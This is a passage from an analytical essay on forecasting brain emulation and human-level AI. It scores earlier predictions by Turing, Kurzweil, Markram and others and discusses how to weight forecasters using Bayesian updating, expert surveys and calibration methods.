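Suppose an emulation has an 80% chance of being feasible by 2075 with such machines and a 30% chance without them. Suppose also that, without the machines, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds an emulation if one is feasible, so P(*E* | not *H*) is 24%. The table shows what happens when a forecaster becomes more confident about the machines.

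| Chance that somebody builds a feasible emulation if the machines exist | P(*E*) when P(*H*) is 70% | P(*E*) when P(*H*) is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 38% |
| 25% | 21% | 20% |

With these invented numbers, even a large rise in confidence about human-level machines hardly changes the forecast for emulation. Whether the forecast rises or falls depends on how many people would still want an emulation. Cheap machine workers would remove the demand for emulated workers, but people would still want emulations to understand brain diseases or to revive those whose brains have been preserved. So would anyone who wants a digital mind and trusts only a brain simulation to be conscious.

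## How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting thinking machines since 1950, and many of their dates have passed, although nobody can yet check a forecast for 2064 or 2125. Optimists' predictions are easier to check than sceptics', because optimists were more likely to name a year.

### Optimists whose dates have passed

The history magazine *American Heritage* (2001) quotes predictions by Turing and two founders of AI, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. The table also includes a 1957 prediction by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, and three from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

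| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes' conversation, an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of telling computer from person | About 2000 | Came true about 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
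| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so by about 1997 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A supercomputer does 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | Came true in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys the same computing power | About 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain scanning has helped produce an effective model of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Missed |

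Turing's prediction eventually came true by a wide margin. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a program and then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, interrogators chose it 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Anyone who concluded in 2001, after the predicted date had passed, that no program could do this would have been wrong.

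Simon and Minsky were also bolder than most of their colleagues. In Michie's 1972 poll, about seven in ten respondents expected human-level intelligence to take 50 years or more. By 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. This famous forecast doesn't belong in the table because Minsky said Darrach had misquoted him.

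In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that the technology for copying a particular person's brain would arrive in about 2040, though people sometimes credit him with predicting brain emulation by 2025. He did expect a model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, drawing heavily on brain scans, some of them made by tiny robots inside the brain. Nobody has built such robots, and the AI systems of 2026 were developed almost entirely without brain scans.

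His price forecast was also too optimistic. In 2020 Nvidia launched a $699 graphics card that did about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, less than 1/300 of what he had forecast. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use narrows the gap but does not close it. But his date of 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test looks much better than it did in 2005. So far Kurzweil has been wrong about how machines would gain abilities but roughly right about how fast, and a single score for his predictions would hide that difference.

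### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. He ended his 2009 TED talk by saying that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience in ten years. A model that can hold a conversation is much harder to build than the detailed computer model he had described at the start of the talk, and he had delivered neither by 2019.

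Markram (2012) gave a more precise schedule in *Scientific American*. His team had modelled a single neuron in 2005 and a column of 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2008. He scheduled models of a complete rodent brain for 2014 and a complete human brain for 2023. Critics objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion connections. Markram agreed, and planned instead to discover the rules by which a brain grows and have a computer apply them.

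In the commentary *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, a neuroscientist recalls being saddened by this plan in 2012. Markram's team had recorded how much neurons vary and then averaged the variation away, though nobody knew how much a brain's activity depends on it. The commentary concedes that the problem had no simple solution then, and that newer projects with much larger datasets still face it.

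Markram was nearly right about computers. He expected a machine around 2020 that could do a billion billion calculations a second on about 20 megawatts. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022, on about 21 megawatts. Modelling the brain went much more slowly. In 2015, a year after the rodent brain was due, Blue Brain published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, whereas a whole rat brain has 200 million by Markram's figure.

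By then Markram also had European funding through the Human Brain Project, which began in October 2013 with a promise of €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The grant proposal was more cautious. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes its aim as building computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", with no deadline for the emulation.

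In 2014 the project's three leaders cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. That July more than 150 neuroscientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), and signatures later passed 750. They wrote that the project was "not on course" and might well miss its goals because its approach was so narrow. They asked for a transparent review and pledged to boycott the project's partner funding if the Commission did not adopt their recommendations. Zach Mainen, who helped to organise the protest, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function".

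The signatories were right that the project might miss its goals. But they were criticising one plan and its managers, and did not say that nobody could ever simulate a brain. Their success as forecasters is therefore evidence against that method, but it gives little support to forecasts of "never".

In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three leaders with a larger group. A month later a mediation committee of 27 people told the project to choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available and to bring back the research on cognition, and the project did both.

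The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It had produced an atlas with maps of more than 200 brain areas, two neuromorphic computers, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and tools for brain research. Its researchers were also using computer models of patients' brains to look for the source of epileptic seizures, in a trial with 356 people.

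The project failed to meet its 2012 schedule. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed it for the European Commission, were nonetheless enthusiastic and reported that it had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." These verdicts are compatible, because many of the targets it exceeded concerned how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it.

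The project received only about 60% of the promised billion, and after 2015 it no longer followed Markram's plan, so his defenders could say that his forecast never had a fair test. That is a reasonable excuse for missing the 2023 target, but a weaker one for the rodent brain, which was due before the reforms. A forecast that depends on ten years of steady funding and agreement should also account for the chance of not getting them.

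Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, funders tend to select the most optimistic applicants, and we should expect the leaders of very large projects to give dates that are too early.

Whether Markram's prediction came true also depends on what counts as a simulated brain. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, which won a major computing prize. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that Markram wrote to IBM calling the work a "hoax" and a "scam". Modha's model neurons were far simpler than Blue Brain's. If such simple neurons are enough, Fudan University's 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons fulfilled Markram's promise five years late, but by the standard he applied to IBM, nobody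 has come close to fulfilling it.

### What sceptics said machines could not do

Sceptics seldom gave dates, so the fairest way to score them is to list the abilities they said machines would lack.

In a 1965 report, Dreyfus observed that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to a program from MIT. His reputation for a failed prediction about chess is undeserved, because he was describing the programs of 1965, not forecasting. He did make a prediction in *What Computers Can't Do*, where he listed activities that he thought no program could handle, including translating between languages and recognising varied and distorted patterns. Neural networks now do both, so the list was wrong as a claim about computers in general.

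In 2001, American Heritage called true conversation with a computer an "ever-receding dream." Its writer had judged an annual contest for conversational programs and could always spot the machine after a couple of questions. That assessment held up for the next 20 years but was wrong by the 25th year.

Unlike most sceptics, Brooks gives dates. In January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to score it every year. He predicted that a program able to keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns would not appear as a laboratory demonstration before 2023 or as a product before 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. If those systems meet his description, Brooks was about two years too pessimistic about the product. He also said that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before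 2048, and that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over 100 years away. Neither forecast has been proved wrong so far.

Nicolelis was wrong about metaphors and irony, but his main claim, that no digital computer can emulate a brain, is still standing.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, try to draw a testable prediction from Searle's argument, which seems impossible to score because he allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a person. People talk about consciousness a great deal, and it is presumably easier to seem conscious if you are. Someone who believes Searle should therefore expect a machine based on modified human brains to seem more conscious than one that runs an algorithm. Chatbots already seem conscious to some of their users, but nobody has built a machine based on modified human brains, so the two can't yet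 be compared. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that Searle might also have rejected the prediction.

Sceptics can also avoid being proved wrong by changing the test a machine must pass. According to American Heritage, after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people decided the result showed only that chess could be reduced to calculation. That may be true, but few people had said so before the match. An optimist does something similar by moving a missed date from 2019 to 2029.

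### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a broader sample, a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI.

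Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer to a survey, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

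Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. They found that the two groups' predictions looked almost identical to each other and to the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and concluded that experts had shown no special skill.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person had *reached* the prediction, and one of the options was "expert authority". An AI researcher who cited computing trends would have counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction,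 and Armstrong supplied new figures:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people working directly on AGI the most optimistic and those with no connection to the field the least. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the figures don't show which group is more accurate. The original finding still circulates, for example in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*.

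The similarity between failed predictions and recent ones is also weak evidence. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the 15 failures were bound to be short forecasts. A 1970 prediction of "in 60 years" could not be among them, however wrong it was.

The cluster remains after the correction. Müller and Bostrom also remark that predictions tend to fall around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. A common explanation is that such a date is close enough to attract interest but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. But forecasts of 16 to 25 years made in 2010 point to dates between 2026 and 2035, and may still prove right.

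Two analyses found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (−0.017).

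AI Impacts had first removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person from the database, which left 65 entries. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. The chance of this happening by luck is one in 64, so the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by around a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with the statements. The difference in dates may arise because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

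Armstrong and Sotala suggest considering what kind of work a prediction assumes. People are fairly good at estimating "grind", or steady work with known methods, and very bad at estimating when someone will have a new insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Its age suggests that a proof is not close, but they thought mathematicians were wise not to guess a date. Anyone who did would need to allow a much wider range of dates than for grind.

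They also considered brain emulation one of the few routes to AI that might need only grind, meaning steady work without new insight. Markram's record counts against this, because the rules for building a brain took insight and did not arrive. The faster computers, which took grind, arrived two years late.

### What non-arrival can teach

A missed date is evidence against the person who gave it, and the more confident they were, the stronger the evidence. Suppose we start by giving three forecasters equal weight. The first gave an invention a 90% chance of arriving by today, the second 10% and the third 0%, and it hasn't arrived.

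Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If *w* is a forecaster's old weight and *F* is their probability of arrival by today, the new weight is

*w* × (1 − *F*) / (the sum of *w* × (1 − *F*) over all the forecasters).

With equal starting weights, the three products are in the proportions 0.1, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 2.

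| Forecaster | Arrival by today | Weight before | Weight after non-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| "Late" | 10% | 33% | 45% |
| "Never" | 0% | 33% | 50% |

"Soon" has lost most of its weight, but "late" and "never" still deserve almost equal weight. Both implied that there would be no artificial brain by now, so the lack of one barely helps us choose between them. Markram's failure supports "late" almost as much as "never", so it doesn't prove Nicolelis right.

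Each year without the invention is only weak evidence for "never" over "late". If the "late" forecaster gives the invention a 1% chance of arriving in each year, ten years without it raise the odds of "never" against "late" by about a tenth, and doubling those odds takes 69 years. But if the invention arrives tomorrow, the odds of "never" drop to zero, because that forecaster gave it no chance of arriving.

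A forecast of "never" looks better than it should over any short period. A single success would refute it and no date can confirm it, but each year without a success makes it look a little more accurate. The prediction "nobody will emulate a human brain this year" has been correct every year since the invention of the computer, but a neuroscientist who expects an emulation in 2125 would have made the same prediction each time, and so would most people who expect one in 2064.

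Partial successes can separate "late" from "never" much faster. Suppose that, given that the invention has not arrived, a milestone on the way to it, such as a worm emulation that learns, had a 90% chance of being reached by now if "soon" is right, 50% if "late" is right and 20% if "never" is right. If researchers reach it, the weights change from 5%, 45% and 50% to about 12%, 61% and 27%. This works only if the sceptic says beforehand how likely the milestone is, because otherwise they can say afterwards that they expected it.

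The arithmetic also depends on reading the forecasts correctly. If "soon" had meant a 50% chance by today instead of 90%, its weight would have fallen only to 21%. Markram gave no probability, so we can't say exactly how much his failed prediction should count against him.

Even forecasters who state their uncertainty can have trouble getting it across. The AI Futures Project named 2027 as the most likely year for certain AI milestones, and several newspapers reported this as a confident prediction. The project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some newspapers also compared that most likely year with a later median, which is a different quantity. The most likely year may have only, say, a 15% chance. If it then passes without the event, the weight given to the forecaster should fall by at most 15% before rescaling.

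When an optimist's predicted date turns out to be wrong and they offer a new one, the new forecast hasn't been tested, because they chose it knowing that the old one had failed. It should initially get as much weight as its argument deserves, or less if the same reasoning led to the old date.

### Other technologies called impossible or imminent

Few predictions about artificial brains can be scored, so one option is to look at other inventions. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class and use the share that succeeded as a starting estimate.

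Stories about mistaken sceptics are common. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and about 25 years later chemists were identifying elements in the sun from its light. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people.

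Optimistic predictions have failed too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion power station supplies a grid yet.

The way people compile both lists biases them. Suppose experts have declared 100 inventions impossible and engineers later built 20 of them. A writer collecting amusing mistakes will find most of the 20, because a success makes the old prediction look silly. The writer will find few of the other 80, because people rarely write about a machine that still doesn't exist. If the writer finds 18 of the 20 and two of the 80, 90% of the inventions in the collection will have been built, although the true share is 20%.

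The bias is reversed for predictions of "soon". People joke about technologies that have been promised for decades without arriving, but when one arrives on time, it becomes an ordinary product and people forget that it was once a forecast.

A usable reference class would start from predictions written down before the outcome was known and chosen without regard to it. A prediction that an invention is impossible would count as undecided while nobody has built it, not as a success for the sceptics. Armstrong and Sotala's database is closer to this than any list of anecdotes, but it still draws on people who chose to make public statements.

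One could use a narrower class, such as the dates scientists set for their own brain-modelling projects. Such dates have a bad record, but Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project had the same founder and much the same method, so they are hardly independent cases. Robert McIntyre's 2023 suggestion of uploading a human brain within five years will add another case in 2028.

It is also hard to decide which past cases are similar. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level machines to perpetual motion, while optimists compare them to flight. The optimists have one good reason for their choice, because birds showed that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and brains show that matter can think, whereas no natural object runs for ever without a source of energy. However, brains do not prove that a digital computer can think, and Nicolelis and Penrose dispute that it can. These examples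 also do not help much with dates. The Wrights flew about ten weeks after the *New York Times* article, while fusion power is still not available 71 years after Bhabha's prediction.

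## Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Past predictions about artificial brains are too few to rank the forecasters, so anyone combining their forecasts must weight them on other grounds. One could favour people who know the subject, people with nothing to gain, or people who have forecast other things well. One could also count everyone equally, and it is surprisingly hard to find a more accurate method.

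### Subject knowledge

A neuroscientist's date for a brain emulation should presumably count for more than a novelist's. Research on forecasting supports giving more weight to the more knowledgeable forecaster when the gap in knowledge is large, but offers much less support when the gap is small.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones, and that experts did no better in their own field than outside it. They did easily beat Berkeley undergraduates, which people who quote the study often leave out. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that the major finding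 was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, calls the nuclear result surprising because the specialists' advantage held even for 25-year forecasts.

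One possible explanation is that a bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists watch, while a border can move after a government suddenly collapses. If so, specialists should be better than others at predicting when someone will scan a whole mouse brain, which also takes years and needs visible equipment. They may be no better at predicting when someone will discover the rules of plasticity.

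No emulation forecasts can be scored in this way, but we can check whether people's answers vary with their expertise. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists to rate their own expertise and to estimate the chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the estimates had a correlation of −0.08 with expertise in memory storage, −0.01 with expertise in brain preservation and 0.14 with expertise in modelling neurons. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and laboratory researchers' estimates did not clearly differ from theorists'.

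Specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories, gave a median estimate of 30%, compared with 50% for the other neuroscientists. The difference was not statistically significant, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the two groups agreed. But only 33 engram specialists took part, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Older respondents also gave somewhat lower estimates.

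Giving the specialists extra weight hardly changes the forecast in this case. Averaging the two groups' medians gives 40%, and the median for everyone together was 41%. The bigger disagreement was between answers clustered near 10% and those clustered near 75%, and self-rated expertise did not predict which answer someone gave.

An expert's specialty also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey about the dangers of advanced AI, reports that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Reading about the dangers may have made researchers more worried, or those who were already worried may have read more.

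Similarly, a neuroscientist who has spent years recording from single cells may never have worked out what a whole-brain scan would cost. So it makes sense to weight experts separately for each part of the problem. Microscopists could estimate when scanning will be ready, physiologists when the rules of plasticity will be known, and chip designers how much computing will cost. A model like Sandberg's could then combine their answers into a date.

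### Who ends up in the sample

Who is invited to a survey and who replies determine whose forecasts it counts, before anyone analyses the results. Müller and Bostrom published enough detail about their four groups to show this effect.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Share of all replies | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 25% | 2048 |
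| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 42% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 15% | 2050 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 17% | 2050 |

People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited to the survey but supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The survey's headline date of 2040 matches this group's median, while the average of the four groups' medians is 2047.

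Seven years is a modest difference, much smaller than the effect of a change in wording in the AI Impacts survey. The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of being able to do most jobs. The median among the most-cited authors was 50%.

Selection is harder to correct when it affects the whole sample. Most of the people Caviola and Saad surveyed had some connection to communities that take conscious machines seriously, such as effective altruism or the online forum LessWrong. Caviola and Saad point out that people who already believed in digital minds may have joined these communities, that members may have reinforced one another's beliefs, or that people may have thought hard about the subject and become more convinced for good reasons. In the last case, discounting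 their answers would be a mistake.

Paying people helps, because it attracts some who have no strong interest in the topic. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues first invited a tenth of their conference group without offering payment. Far fewer of them replied, so the researchers decided to pay everyone. They also found no significant differences in age, education, publications or type of research between people who finished the survey and people who stopped after the background questions. This is reassuring, but the two groups may still have had different opinions about emulation.

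### When motive is a fair reason to discount

Markram needed funders to believe that a brain model was about ten years away. Robert McIntyre's company, Nectome, develops brain preservation, which looks more attractive if people expect uploading soon. Sceptics have interests too. Nicolelis, Landgrebe and Smith have published books arguing that an artificial brain can't be built, and would lose face if someone built one. A neuroscientist whose research the Human Brain Project had cut also had something to gain from criticising the project.

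A motive matters to the extent that it would lead someone to make the same statement whether or not it was true. Suppose you give an invention a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and then an expert announces that it will. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(announcement if true) / P(announcement if false).

A founder who is raising money might make the announcement 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should raise your estimate only from 10% to 11%. A scientist with nothing to gain might make it 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the scientist instead should raise your estimate from 10% to 57%.

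The founder's announcement is almost no evidence for the invention, but it is not evidence against it either. People who dismiss a technology because its promoters exaggerate often mistakenly count the exaggeration against it, and end up with a lower estimate than they started with.

By the same rule, statements people make against their own interests deserve extra weight. Anton Arkhipov helped build the simulation of a mouse's cortex, so his statement that the simulation lacks plasticity is more telling than the same statement from a rival.

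Discounting for motive is fair when we have to take someone's word for something, such as unpublished results or a hunch about how hard a problem is, but not when anyone can check the argument. Schons may want research on brain emulation to grow, but readers can check the price of microscopes. Nicolelis's reputation may depend on the claim that no algorithm can describe a brain, but that doesn't affect whether the claim is true. At most, knowing someone's motive helps us see where to look for mistakes. For example, someone who wants to show that costs have collapsed may choose the highest available figure for past costs.

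Sarma and colleagues count investment as a useful signal because investors lose money if they are wrong, but they also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. These positions are compatible if we consider who would bear the loss. A company that spends its own profits on a brain emulation gives stronger evidence of what it believes than one that announces an ambitious date for one to raise other people's money.

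### Forecasting skill

In Tetlock's original study, only style of thinking separated better forecasters from worse ones. He called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. We might therefore give less weight to Kurzweil, who derives his dates from accelerating trends, and to Landgrebe and Smith, who derive "never" from a theory of complex systems. But the study measured average accuracy on political questions, and a forecast based on one big idea is sometimes right.

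Later tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who are unusually accurate on many kinds of questions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. This is an impressive advantage, but it is for forecasts made months ahead.

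A tournament in 2022 compared such people with subject experts. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

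The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that now have known answers. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. Educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

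Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
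| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results came largely from one surprise, how fast language models improved, so together they should favour the experts by something closer to the ratio for a single test, between two and four to one. If the tests were independent, we could use Bayes' rule to multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

Even that may exaggerate how well the experts understood AI. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may expect more of new technology in general. Brain emulation depends partly on software, where optimism has recently made forecasts more accurate, and partly on expensive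 laboratory equipment, where it may not.

The tournament did not show whose long-run forecasts deserve more weight. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about risks over the rest of the century were all close to zero.

How accurately people forecast the near term has not settled the argument over dates either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom joined through a newsletter and social media. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict that test scores will rise rapidly and still expect a long wait if they think the scores are weak evidence of how well machines can do real work.

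The most useful scores therefore come from questions on which the two sides disagree. One is whether a small brain will be emulated by Schons's 2034 deadline, because the median neuroscientist expected even a worm to take longer.

Skilled forecasters and AI researchers also disagree about conscious machines. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the seven professional forecasters gave a median probability of 15% that a digital mind would exist by 2040, compared with 50% from the people who work on AI research and policy. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so one or two different forecasters could have changed it a good deal. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI, which is a reason not to adopt the 15% automatically. But nobody has scored a forecast of when a machine became conscious, and it may be impossible to do so.

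The choice of weights matters less here than the gap suggests. Digital-mind researchers gave 50.5%, and philosophers and other academics gave 35%. The average of the four groups' medians is 38%, and giving the seven forecasters half the weight lowers it only to 30%.

One could now ask an AI instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on the usual kinds of questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, as many questions about artificial brains do.

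### Tests that need no long record

Himmelstein (2021) calls the lack of any scored forecasts the "cold start problem". Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a way round it that engineers have used to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It works as follows:

1. The organiser asks experts questions in their field whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not.
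2. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. There should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The organiser counts how often the truth falls into each of the four ranges that these values create. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in the four ranges.
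4. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by bad luck, miss those shares by at least as much.
5. The organiser multiplies this by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

For step 4, let *N* be the number of questions, *s*ᵢ the share of true answers in range *i*, and *p*ᵢ the ideal share. The organiser calculates

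*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a *D* at least that large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that on ten questions, one expert has 1, 4, 5 and 0 answers in the four ranges. *D* is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. A more overconfident expert has 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten answers fall outside ranges that should have caught nine. *D* is 15 and the score is 0.002, which would leave this expert with almost no influence.

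Brain mapping offers plenty of suitable questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in flies, how many types moved the feeding tube? | 14 |
| How many neurons did researchers identify in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that they mapped in 2024? | About 16,000 |
| How many times faster did Google's PATHFINDER make proofreading on high-quality images? | 84 |
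| What share of odour sources did a simulated fly reach after researchers had rewired its brain at random? | 18% |

Questions about published experiments would only test the memory of experts who have read the papers, so it would be better to ask experts to predict the results of experiments that are about to be published.

Good evidence supports the method in other fields. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. But his test questions usually resemble the questions the organisers want answered. Someone who can estimate the number of neurons in a piece of cortex may be no better than others at predicting when a human brain will be emulated.

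Another approach is to test forecasting ability directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. It could show which neuroscientists reason well about probabilities, but the accuracy it predicts is again on questions that have already been settled.

Researchers can also score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, this works almost as well as scoring forecasts against real outcomes, because the average of many forecasts is usually quite accurate and someone who can predict it probably has a good idea of the truth. But if the whole crowd is wrong, as it was on the AI questions of 2022, the method rewards people for sharing its mistake.

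Caviola and Saad checked about 50 possible links between skill at predicting peers and opinions about digital minds. Four were significant at the usual 5% level, but chance alone would produce two or three, and none of the four remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Most consistently, people who predicted their peers well expected digital minds to multiply faster once the first one existed. Caviola and Saad add that these people may simply have guessed correctly who else was taking the survey.

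The neuroscientists' own estimates of the chance of decoding memories correlated at 0.76 with the estimates they expected from others, so most of them seem to have assumed that their colleagues thought as they did. If everyone does this, the people who best predict the median are those whose own views are already close to it, and giving them more weight only pulls the combined forecast towards the middle. Few of the neuroscientists were in the middle, because their answers fell into two clusters.

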